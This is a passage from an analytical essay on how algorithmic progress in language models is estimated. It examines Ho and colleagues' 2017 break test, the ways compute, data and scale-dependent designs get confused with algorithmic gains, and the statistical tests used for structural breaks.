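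These estimates are too uncertain to show that nearly all the progress came from better use of training text, even though they point that way. Neither yearly coefficient differed significantly from zero. The two also moved in opposite directions across resampled datasets, so only their combined effect was reasonably stable. A test for a break has to estimate these coefficients separately for two periods.

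As with the ImageNet operation counts, a tool can generally affect this series only by leading to better algorithms. Tools that allow longer contexts are an exception. A model's context is the preceding text it can use when predicting a token. More context usually lowers the loss, but the 6ND formula doesn't count the extra attention operations it requires. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly benefit of growing contexts is 10% to 60% of the benefit from algorithmic progress. FlashAttention, which reduces the computing resources needed for long contexts, could therefore raise measured progress directly, but it came out too late to explain any change in 2017.

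### Two versions of the eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of about eight months in both their March 2024 preprint and the version published later at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The preprint's abstract reports a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the NeurIPS abstract reports a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one, but the later interval is wider because it combines results from many variants of the equation, whereas the preprint's uses only the one Ho and colleagues preferred. Using 95% intervals for both versions makes them easier to compare.

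| Estimate | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several equations combined | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |

Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data, corrected errors and changed how they combined the equations. The corrections contributed to a drop of more than two months in the preferred estimate. That drop is well within the stated uncertainty, but as large as some of the changes of pace that researchers might hope to detect with a break test. The lower end of the combined interval, 0.9 months, would mean a ten-thousandfold gain every year, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of rates that fast.

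In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill objected that developers with better algorithms may also choose different amounts of compute, which would bias the estimated rate. Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but Epoch AI reports that the bug changed the numbers very little.

### How the break test worked

To test for a break at the start of 2017, Ho and colleagues added a variable S to their preferred equation. S equals 0 for models published before 1 January 2017 and 1 for later models. The simplest way to use it is to replace β_year with β_year + bS and to treat α_year the same way. Suppose β_data is 0.040, and β_year and b are both 0.020. The effectiveness of training text then doubles every 16.6 months before 2017 and every 8.3 months afterwards. If b is zero, the pace does not change in 2017.

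Ho and colleagues repeated the test with cutoffs at the start of 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2020. The median doubling time was shorter after all five cutoffs, including 2017. They describe the difference for 2017 as "very pronounced" and the others as mostly marginal. They show the doubling times in a chart but don't list the values. The NeurIPS version keeps the test and describes the result in the same words, even though the data and the main estimate had changed.

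They conclude that the test does not provide strong evidence of a drastic speedup. They add that weaker effects remain possible because their approach is "statistically under-powered", meaning it would often miss a real change of moderate size.

Some public statements about the study went further. An article by MIT CSAIL, the computer science lab where some of the researchers worked, reported no evidence of a speedup or slowdown. In the same article, Besiroglu says the team's preferred explanation is that algorithmic progress "has remained at a roughly constant rate". He was discussing why algorithms account for a shrinking share of the improvement in language models, and faster growth in compute from about 2018 is a reasonable explanation. But the study's test was underpowered, so it cannot establish that the rate was constant, and all five of its median estimates are in the direction of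 acceleration.

The five tests share most of their data, so their agreement provides less evidence than five independent tests would. Only models published from 2016 to 2019 fall before some cutoffs and after others. If the few early models happen to suggest slow progress, all five tests will tend to show an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues also made simpler comparisons, measuring how much less compute later models needed to match the performance of a well-known model. In the preprint, the doubling time was 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The NeurIPS version gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi. All of these comparisons begin in 2019 or later, and some of the doubling times are shorter and others longer than the eight-month average for the whole period. They do not suggest that progress in those years was much faster than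 average, though each comparison uses only a handful of models.

### Why 2017 stands out

A lasting change of pace should be visible at more than one cutoff. Suppose the doubling time fell from 24 months to 8 at the start of 2017, and the data are spread evenly from the start of 2012 to the start of 2023. The average pace on each side of the five cutoffs would then be as follows.

| Cutoff at the start of | Doubling time before (months) | Doubling time after (months) |
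|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24.0 | 8.8 |
| 2017 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| 2018 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 2019 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| 2020 | 13.7 | 8.0 |

Ho and colleagues found a large gap only with the cutoff at 2017. The gap opens when the cutoff moves from 2016 to 2017, which shifts only the models published in 2016 into the earlier period, and mostly closes when the cutoff moves to 2018, which shifts only those from 2017. The apparent acceleration in the ImageNet records similarly depended on which side of the split a single model fell.

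This doesn't rule out a real break in 2017. Ho and colleagues note that the data are sparse before 2017. Most models before a 2020 cutoff would therefore come from the fast years after 2017, and the gap would fade sooner than in the table. A 2016 cutoff leaves even fewer early models, so their estimated pace could be badly wrong by chance. Ho and colleagues also tried five cutoffs, which makes it more likely that at least one would stand out by luck.

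If there was a break, it could have several causes. Besides PyTorch and tensor cores, the candidates from 2017 include TensorFlow 1.0, released in February, and the transformer, a design from Google researchers that underlies nearly all current large language models. A variable that switches from 0 to 1 at the start of the year cannot separate the effects of these events, because they all happened after the switch.

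The timing counts against all of these explanations. Researchers needed time to adopt a new framework or chip, and most of the work behind models published early in 2017 was done in 2016. If PyTorch, TensorFlow 1.0 or tensor cores had sharply accelerated progress, the gap should be about as clear with a cutoff at the start of 2018 as it is with the 2017 cutoff. The transformer fits even less well, because the earliest decoder-only transformer in the dataset (the type used in GPT models) dates from 2018. A 2018 cutoff also puts all such models on the later side, but the gap is only marginal.

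Changes in how researchers tested and trained their models could also have created or exaggerated a gap:

- **Benchmarks.** WikiText appeared only in 2016, so the evidence on earlier progress must come largely from Penn Treebank. The preferred equation allows for differences in difficulty between the benchmarks, but assumes that progress is equally fast on all of them. If progress on Penn Treebank was slower, the test could mistake a change of benchmark for an acceleration.
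- **Tokens.** Later models often split text into parts of words instead of whole words. In one LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, this change alone cut perplexity by about 30%. Ho and colleagues equate a year of algorithmic progress with a reduction of about 10%, so the switch could look like more than three years of progress. They expect it to exaggerate improvement from around the time of the first GPT model, in 2018.
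- **Repeated training.** The main analysis counts each training text once, although some researchers trained their models on the same text 100 to 1,000 times. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass in the NeurIPS version, the estimated doubling time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 22. If the number of passes changed over the years, the measured pace could change as well.

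Ho and colleagues checked whether tokens distorted their average rate. Adding a term for vocabulary size changed the preprint's doubling time only from 8.4 to 8.0 months, probably because most models tested on the same benchmark used similar vocabularies. Tokens are therefore less likely to have seriously distorted the overall estimate. A one-time switch could still matter more for a before-and-after comparison, because it would mainly affect one side.

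### How much the transformer contributed

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution separately by multiplying the predicted loss of every transformer by a constant below 1. In the fitted model, transformers have a 4.6% lower loss than other designs with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training text. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

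Loss falls slowly as models grow, so even this small difference in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. In the preprint's main fit, doubling the compute by enlarging the model and its training text equally lowers one term of the equation by 2.3% and the other by 1.4%. A 4.6% reduction is therefore equivalent to between 2 and 3.4 doublings, or roughly a fourfold to tenfold increase in compute. For the same reason, a small error in the estimated loss becomes a large error in the gain, which helps explain the wide interval.

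The 7.2-fold figure also assumes a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, but about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, the estimate is 6.6. The NeurIPS version raises the main figure to 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5, although its conclusion still gives the preprint's range. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) showed the gain growing with scale. That paper credits Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold estimate, but the number appears to come from Hernandez and Brown, who found a 61-fold gain over an older design in English-to-French translation. Ho and colleagues only quote that result.

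A 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. If it entered the data gradually from 2018 to 2022, on top of a steady doubling time of 8.4 months, the doubling time for those five years would appear to be 6.0 months. A one-off invention can therefore look like a faster pace while researchers are still adopting it. But a change from 8.4 to 6.0 months is moderate, and it would again show up at least as clearly with a 2018 cutoff as with a 2017 one.

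Excluding transformers would better separate their effect from that of the tools. If progress among the other designs also sped up after 2017, the transformer could not be the whole explanation, and a shared cause such as better software would become more plausible. Ho and colleagues estimated only one average rate for these designs, using 127 models. The central estimate was a doubling time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that algorithms got worse, and at −30.6 months the compute needed would double about every two and a half years. With the corrected data in the NeurIPS version, the 90% interval still ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. The data were therefore insufficient to establish whether these older designs had improved at all, let alone whether their improvement sped up after 2017.

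## Why separating compute from algorithms can hide or invent a break

When a language model from 2020 beats one from 2016, part of the improvement comes from extra compute and part from better algorithms. Analysts see only the total and have to estimate the split. Because compute growth has changed pace over time, an error in that estimate can make algorithmic progress appear to speed up or slow down partway through a series. A chip that only led laboratories to train larger models can seem to have led them to better algorithms, and a real gain in algorithms can be credited to compute.

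### Compute and publication date rise together

Suppose training compute doubles every year and the best score on some test rises by 6 points every year. An analyst wants to know how many points come from a doubling of compute and how many from a year of better algorithms. Each row of this table gives a split that fits the data perfectly.

| Points per doubling of compute | Points per year from algorithms | Implied doubling time for algorithms |
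|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | No progress |
| 4 | 2 | 24 months |
| 3 | 3 | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months |

An analyst can tell which row is right only from models with unusually high or low compute for their date, and real datasets have a limited number of them. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected the training compute of 123 notable systems. Among the 98 they used from 2010 to 2022, publication date alone accounts for 70% of the variation in the logarithm of compute (R² = 0.70). This correlation multiplies the standard error of the yearly coefficient by 1/√(1 − R²), making it 1.8 times as large as it would be if compute and date were unrelated. An analyst would need 3.3 times as many models to offset this. For systems from 2012 onwards, R² is 0.58 and the standard error is 1.5 times as large. The correlation in the language-model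 data may differ, but Ho and colleagues say that scaling and new algorithms arrived together there too, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

A small error in the value of compute has a large effect on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose compute doubles every 6 months and algorithms double its effectiveness every 8 months. Effective compute then grows by 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 doublings a year. If the analyst undervalues each doubling by 10%, it takes 3.5/0.9 = 3.9 doublings to explain the same improvement. Subtracting the 2 physical doublings leaves 1.9 for algorithms, a doubling time of 6.4 months instead of 8. Overvaluing each doubling by 10% gives 10.2 months.

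The same kind of mistake can create a false break. In the test-score example, imagine that a new chip lets laboratories double their compute twice a year instead of once, and that each doubling is worth 6 points. Scores then rise by 12 points a year instead of 6, and compute explains all of the improvement in both periods. An analyst who thinks a doubling is worth only 3 points will credit algorithms with 3 points a year before the chip and 6 after it, and will report that the doubling time for algorithmic progress fell from 12 months to 6.

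The opposite mistake, overestimating how much compute contributes, hides a real break. If a doubling of compute is worth 3 points, algorithmic progress became twice as fast after the chip arrived. An analyst who thinks a doubling is worth 6 points will find no algorithmic progress in either period.

Adding a break term to the regression doesn't solve this. Without that term, the sudden change in the growth of compute would help the analyst estimate the effect of compute on scores, because scores should bend at the same time. Once the equation lets algorithmic progress bend there too, either compute or algorithms could explain the bend in scores, and the analyst again has to rely on the few models that lie far from the trend.

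### Faster code can count as compute or as algorithms

All of this assumes that analysts know how much compute each model used. They often estimate it from training time, and can then mistake a faster library for a better algorithm, as with the image classifiers.

If a library raises utilisation from 20% to 40% on a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the chip performs twice as many FLOP in an hour. A researcher can then finish the same training in half the time, or do twice as much in the same time. The last column below shows what an analyst would calculate from chip-hours by assuming 30% utilisation throughout, as Erdil and Besiroglu often did.

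| Training run | Chip-hours | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old library | 1,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 10.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| New library, same training | 500 | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| New library, twice the training | 1,000 | 14.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The library never counts as algorithmic progress when compute is measured in actual FLOP, but it looks like a twofold algorithmic gain when FLOP is estimated. A researcher who uses it to reproduce the old result seems to need half the compute, and one who uses it to train further seems to get a better result from the same compute.

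If the whole field switched to the new library over two years, the chip-hour method would add half a doubling a year to measured progress. A true doubling time of 8 months would look like 6 months during the switch and then return to 8. Progress would appear to speed up and then slow down, although the pace of invention never changed.

Many datasets mix the two kinds of estimate. Sevilla and colleagues calculated compute from the model's design in some cases and from GPU time in others. When they applied both methods to a few papers, the estimates differed by up to a factor of two, which is as large as the library's effect in the example. If early papers report training times and later ones report enough detail to count operations, the change of method can itself create a break.

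FLOP counts avoid that error, but they can hide how much a tool mattered. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that much engineering work only keeps utilisation from falling as chips get faster and training runs spread across more of them. If a new chip has twice the peak speed of its predecessor, but old code achieves 20% utilisation on it instead of 40%, training is no faster than before. If engineers then write a library that restores utilisation to 40%, the laboratory can use twice the compute. An outside analyst would see constant utilisation and a doubling of compute, and would record no algorithmic progress. Without the library, the compute used would not have grown at all, but the analyst could learn little about that from the smooth trend.

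Byrnes puts such work under compute, and warns that also counting it under algorithms would be double counting. In his example, a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company doubled its chips, it now has twice the compute, but someone who also counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain will conclude that effective compute tripled. Byrnes suspects that an estimate of fourfold progress a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes gains of this sort. This is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, but the double counting he describes would be an error in any estimate.

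Utilisation cannot keep adding to measured progress, because it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 20% to that maximum is a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, which equals about a year and a half of progress on a trend that doubles every eight months. In a series based on chip-hours, such a gain would produce at most a level break.

### Laboratories choose how much to train

Whitfill pointed out a problem that accurate FLOP counts would not fix. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that algorithmic quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. But some laboratories are ahead of others, and what they know about their own methods probably affects how much data and compute they use.

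Whitfill simplifies the problem by looking only at training data. Let D be the amount of data, Y the year, and ε a laboratory's algorithmic advantage over others in the same year. The true relationship is

ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × Y − βε.

The rate of progress is β_year/β. An analyst cannot observe ε, and omitting it from the regression biases the estimated rate unless ε is unrelated to D. Suppose the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data. The regression then attributes part of the effect of their algorithms to data, so the estimate of β is too high, the estimate of β_year is too low, and algorithmic progress appears slower than it was. If the laboratories with better algorithms use less data, progress appears faster than it was.

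Better algorithms could plausibly go with either larger or smaller datasets. A company with skilled data engineers may have both better algorithms and larger datasets. But a company with a large algorithmic lead may not need to pay for more data, while a weaker rival has to make up the difference with scale. Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, added random differences in algorithmic quality, and ran 1,000 simulations for each degree of correlation between quality and dataset size. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume, so the results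 only illustrate the possible bias.

He also roughly compares β with experimental results. When researchers hold the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of training text, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", and much of the gap may have another cause. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove, but Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no minimum loss, so its exponents have to describe the total loss. Suppose the loss is 3.0, of which 0.6 depends on the amount of text. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the text cuts the 0.6 to 0.46, which lowers the total by 4.5%. An equation with no minimum would fit that drop with an exponent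 of 0.067. The yearly coefficient would shrink in about the same proportion, so the estimated rate of progress, which is the ratio of the two, would hardly change. Ho and colleagues tried adding a minimum loss and got nearly the same exponents, but the fitted minimum was about zero, so this barely tested the explanation.

For trend breaks, the most important part of Whitfill's result is the formula for the bias, which depends on how fast datasets grow. Let A be the true rate of algorithmic progress and g the growth rate of data. The regression then gives, on average,

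measured rate = A − r(A + g), where r = c/(v + c).

Here c is the covariance between dataset size and algorithmic advantage, and v is the variation in dataset size that remains after removing its trend over time. Suppose c is −v/3, so r is −0.5, and the true rate of algorithmic progress is one doubling a year. If datasets also double once a year, the measured rate is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 doublings a year. If datasets start to double twice a year, it rises to 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The apparent doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.8, although neither the true rate nor the way laboratories make their choices has changed. If c is +v/3 instead, the same change in data growth looks like a slowdown, from a doubling every 24 months to one every 48.

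A tool could also change the correlation between compute and algorithmic quality. A free framework that spreads good methods from the leading laboratories to everyone else would reduce the differences in quality between them. A scarce chip that only the most skilled laboratories can obtain would strengthen the correlation. Either could change the bias, and so the measured pace of algorithmic progress, around its release.

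Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, analysts could look for an event that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their algorithms. The release of a chip would not work here, because whether chips lead to better algorithms is the question under study.

### One old idea can look like steady progress

Compute and algorithms would be hard to separate even if an analyst measured compute perfectly and every laboratory used the same methods, because scale-dependent innovations such as the transformer save more compute in larger training runs. Ho and colleagues get a 22,000-fold gain by extending their average rate from 2014 to 2023, far more than any gain they observed directly. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this figure and found that gains in small models could account for very little of it.

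The first experiments were ablations, which replaced one modern component of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older one and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving a normalisation step to its modern position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, the most of any architectural change. Switching to the modern form of that step reduced it by a factor of 1.09, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) by 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

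These gains also overlapped. The separate gains from improvements since the original transformer multiply to 3.55, but a model with all of them was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. For the change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to 76-fold, still about 290 times too small.

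Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million and 29 million parameters respectively, and fitted a curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = k × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the assumed minimum loss. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so transformers benefit more from each increase in compute. Setting the two losses equal shows how their advantage grows. The LSTM compute that matches a transformer trained with C is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The gain is that amount divided by C, so it grows as C^0.39. Expressed in terms of the LSTM's compute instead, it grows as C^0.28. By contrast, a transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed the slope.

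The other strongly scale-dependent innovation was a change in how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Under the earlier "Kaplan" rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the "Chinchilla" rule that replaced it, the model would be about 2.8 times as large and the text about 3.5 times as much. Following the wrong rule wastes a lot of compute only in large runs.

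In the latest version of their paper, from November 2026, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the frontier in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Scale-independent innovations | 2.6-fold |
| All combined | 3,360-fold |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. The total comes to about 2.1-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold.

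The 3,360-fold estimate is uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude short of the frontier. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also found little earlier research on how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that two innovations supply most of the gain is more robust, since it held throughout these variations. It might even be an understatement, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage of mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that advantage also grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP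 in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

To see the effect on trend breaks, suppose everyone adopts a new design whose advantage over the old one grows with compute, C, as C^0.3, and nobody invents anything afterwards. The advantage grows 2^0.3 = 1.23-fold a year if compute doubles every year, and 4^0.3 = 1.52-fold if compute quadruples. The last column adds genuine progress of one doubling a year.

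| Yearly growth of compute | Apparent yearly progress with no new ideas | Doubling time with no new ideas | Doubling time with one genuine doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.23-fold | 40 months | 9.2 months |
| 4-fold | 1.52-fold | 20 months | 7.5 months |

A chip that raises compute growth from twofold to fourfold a year will therefore create a slope break in measured algorithmic progress even if it doesn't affect research. The saving is real, in the sense that someone still using the old design would need ever more compute to keep up, but the acceleration comes from larger training runs.

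The size of the effect depends on what the analyst compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which their advantage stays at a factor of two. Hernandez and Brown's image series is partly protected from this problem because it always measures the compute needed to match AlexNet, and so does not move to larger scales. Ho and colleagues pool models across more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and their preferred equation has no term for gains that grow with scale.

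Forethought estimates how much this matters using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at constant compute came from the switch to transformers. The newer, lower total would change these numbers, but probably not the conclusion that a large part of measured progress came from scaling up.

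### Better data can look like better algorithms

Better training data is another rival explanation, besides scale. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, who led the language-model study, argues that it explains much of the gain that researchers have credited to algorithms. He finds it hard to believe that design changes alone could account for tenfold progress a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their architectures are fairly similar.

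Ho draws on Millidge (2025), whose *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* attributes much of the improvement to a shift from raw web pages to filtered and artificially generated text. Training on text from a larger model can save especially large amounts of compute. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the earlier BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so the thirty- to forty-fold saving looks like an algorithmic gain.

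*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from newer data with those from newer model recipes. Patel and Han took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlap a good deal. Together they reduced compute 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the two factors would give 44-fold. Patel and Han also warn that small models may benefit more from careful filtering than large ones do. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than model design at this scale, but it doesn't establish the same for the largest models.

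Data may matter less for perplexity, the measure in Ho and colleagues' break test, than for performance on tasks. Byrnes expects better data to show up mainly in benchmarks and applications. Even so, the choice of text can have a large effect on perplexity when the training data resemble the test. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, without increasing the total amount of text, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At their rate of about 10% a year, the change would look like almost four years of algorithmic progress. GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia, which later became a common ingredient. Algorithms from around 2019 may therefore look worse than they were, and progress over the next few years may look faster than it was. Ho and colleagues expect this to affect only a few models,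 but that can be enough to change the result of a break test.

The equation cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. If a widely used text collection came out in the same year as a framework, the test would show one combined change. An analyst could separate the two effects only by retraining models with the data held fixed.

### The growth of compute has had breaks of its own

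Several of these problems make a change in compute growth look like a change in algorithmic progress. Sevilla and colleagues found a very large break in compute growth around 2010.

| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time of training compute (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009, all | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 2010–2022, all | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
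| 2010–2016, all | 20 | 5.3 | 3.9 to 8.5 |
| 2016–2022, all | 79 | 6.7 | 4.9 to 10.0 |
| 2016–2022, largest only | 19 | 10.7 | 7.9 to 25.6 |

Compute grew about 1.5-fold a year before 2010 and 4.4-fold a year afterwards. The intervals for the two periods are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a slope break, with no visible jump. Sevilla and colleagues could not date it precisely, because the later trend is almost the same whether it starts in 2010 or 2012. CUDA was released three years before that range begins, and Theano arrived within it, but so did AlexNet and the rise of deep learning, which Sevilla and colleagues associate with the change. We therefore cannot tell from this series how much of the break the tools caused.

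There may also have been a level break in late 2015, when companies began to train a group of much larger systems, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. These used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other notable systems, whose compute use continued on its earlier trend, doubling every 5.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large systems by eye and only afterwards found a statistical rule that would select them. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

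Mixing the two groups can produce false breaks even in the compute series. An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. A later analysis by Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Together, these results suggest an extreme acceleration followed by a near halt. Sevilla and colleagues, who used data on far more systems, attribute both results to the arrival of the large-scale group partway through, which made growth look too fast in the first analysis and too slow in the second.

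Sevilla also found in 2021 that growth in the number of parameters in language models sped up between 2016 and 2018, to a doubling every 4 to 8 months, compared with the usual 18 to 24 months across all fields. The period of this speedup includes the start of 2017, the only cutoff at which Ho and colleagues found a large gap in algorithmic progress. If their regression undervalued additional parameters, the faster growth of models would have looked like faster algorithmic progress from about that time. Scale dependence fits the date less well, because the first GPT-style transformer in their data is from 2018. Neither explanation has direct support, but under either one, a gap in 2017 need not have come from a tool or from any change in research.

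Later work has largely confirmed the pace after 2010. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 update by Sevilla and Roldán, which estimated that frontier training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every 5.2 to 6 months. It is less clear whether growth continued at that pace. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 strengthened doubts about ever larger initial training runs, but argues that the race to scale them up isn't over. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho says that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does.

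A slowdown in compute could hide a real acceleration in algorithms. Suppose compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year while a new tool raised the pace of invention from 1 doubling a year to 1.3. If a design's advantage grows with compute C as C^0.3, scaling would add 0.6 doublings a year before the change and 0.3 after it. Measured progress would be 1.6 doublings a year throughout, so a break test would find no break.

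## How large a break the data could show, and when it should appear

Even without offsetting changes in compute, a real acceleration can be missed if a series has too few points, or covers too few years, for the change to stand out from ordinary scatter. The six ImageNet records would reliably reveal a tool's effect only if the pace of progress more than doubled. The language-model data could reveal an increase of about 50% at best, and probably only a much larger one. Researchers also take years to adopt a tool, so the bend should appear well after its release, when other tools have also arrived.

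### Testing one date, any date or several

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, showed how to test whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. To apply this to a tool's release, an analyst fits one straight line to the whole series on a logarithmic scale, and then separate lines to the points before and after the release. Let S₀ be the sum of squared distances from the single line, and S₁ and S₂ the sums for the separate lines. With n points,

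F = [(S₀ − S₁ − S₂)/2] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 4)].

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F has to be larger than chance would usually produce to indicate a break. For the ImageNet records and the release of TensorFlow, S₀ is 0.380, S₁ is 0 (a line fits two points exactly) and S₂ is 0.308, so F is 0.23. With so few points, F would have to exceed 19.0 to be significant at the 5% level. The result for PyTorch is the same, because no record falls between the two releases.

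The 5% threshold holds only if the analyst picks the date without looking at the data. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 1993) covers the case where the date is unknown. The analyst calculates the statistic for every date in some range and keeps the largest value. Testing many dates makes a large value more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. A corrigendum to the paper (Andrews 2003) gives these 5% thresholds.

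| What may change | One date fixed in advance | Any date in the middle 20% of the series | Any date in the middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, such as the slope | 3.79 | 6.40 | 8.68 |
| Two coefficients, such as slope and level | 5.97 | 9.13 | 11.72 |

For a single coefficient, the statistic is the squared ratio of the estimated change to its standard error. A slope change therefore has to reach 1.95 standard errors if the break date is fixed in advance, but 2.95 if the analyst searches for the date across the middle 70% of the sample.

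These thresholds are only a guide for data on algorithmic progress. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found in *Testing Parameter Stability* that such thresholds perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the noise is uneven, and compute and publication date are both about as persistent as a variable can be. A safer method is to simulate many series with no break and record the largest test statistic from each.

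Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this with a benchmark of how well AI models design machine learning experiments. They scanned the release dates of 17 models and compared the largest F with those from 3,000 simulated series. One measure, how efficiently a model used compute relative to human experts, had a clear break in December 2025, when its doubling time fell from 14 months to 3.0 (F = 26.5, p < 0.001). The models' final scores gave a largest F of 7.2, on the same date. That would be significant at a date fixed in advance, where about 3.8 is enough, but after the scan p was 0.12. The date of the efficiency break was uncertain even though the pace had changed almost fivefold. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, the break fell on the same model's release only 48% of the time.

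With ten candidate releases, an analyst might prefer to look for several breaks at once. Bai and Perron (1998) developed the theory for this in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*. The method chooses the set of break dates that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors, subject to a minimum length for each segment. Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that an efficient algorithm needs to consider at most n(n + 1)/2 segments, which is 26,796 for 231 observations and takes little computing time. The amount of data is a tighter limit. A line fits any two points exactly, so each sloping segment needs at least three points to leave any error to measure, and six records have room for one break at most. Searching for breaks one at a time doesn't solve this, since Casini and Perron report that the usual guarantee for that shortcut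 fails when the breaks are in a linear trend.

### The smallest change of slope that would show

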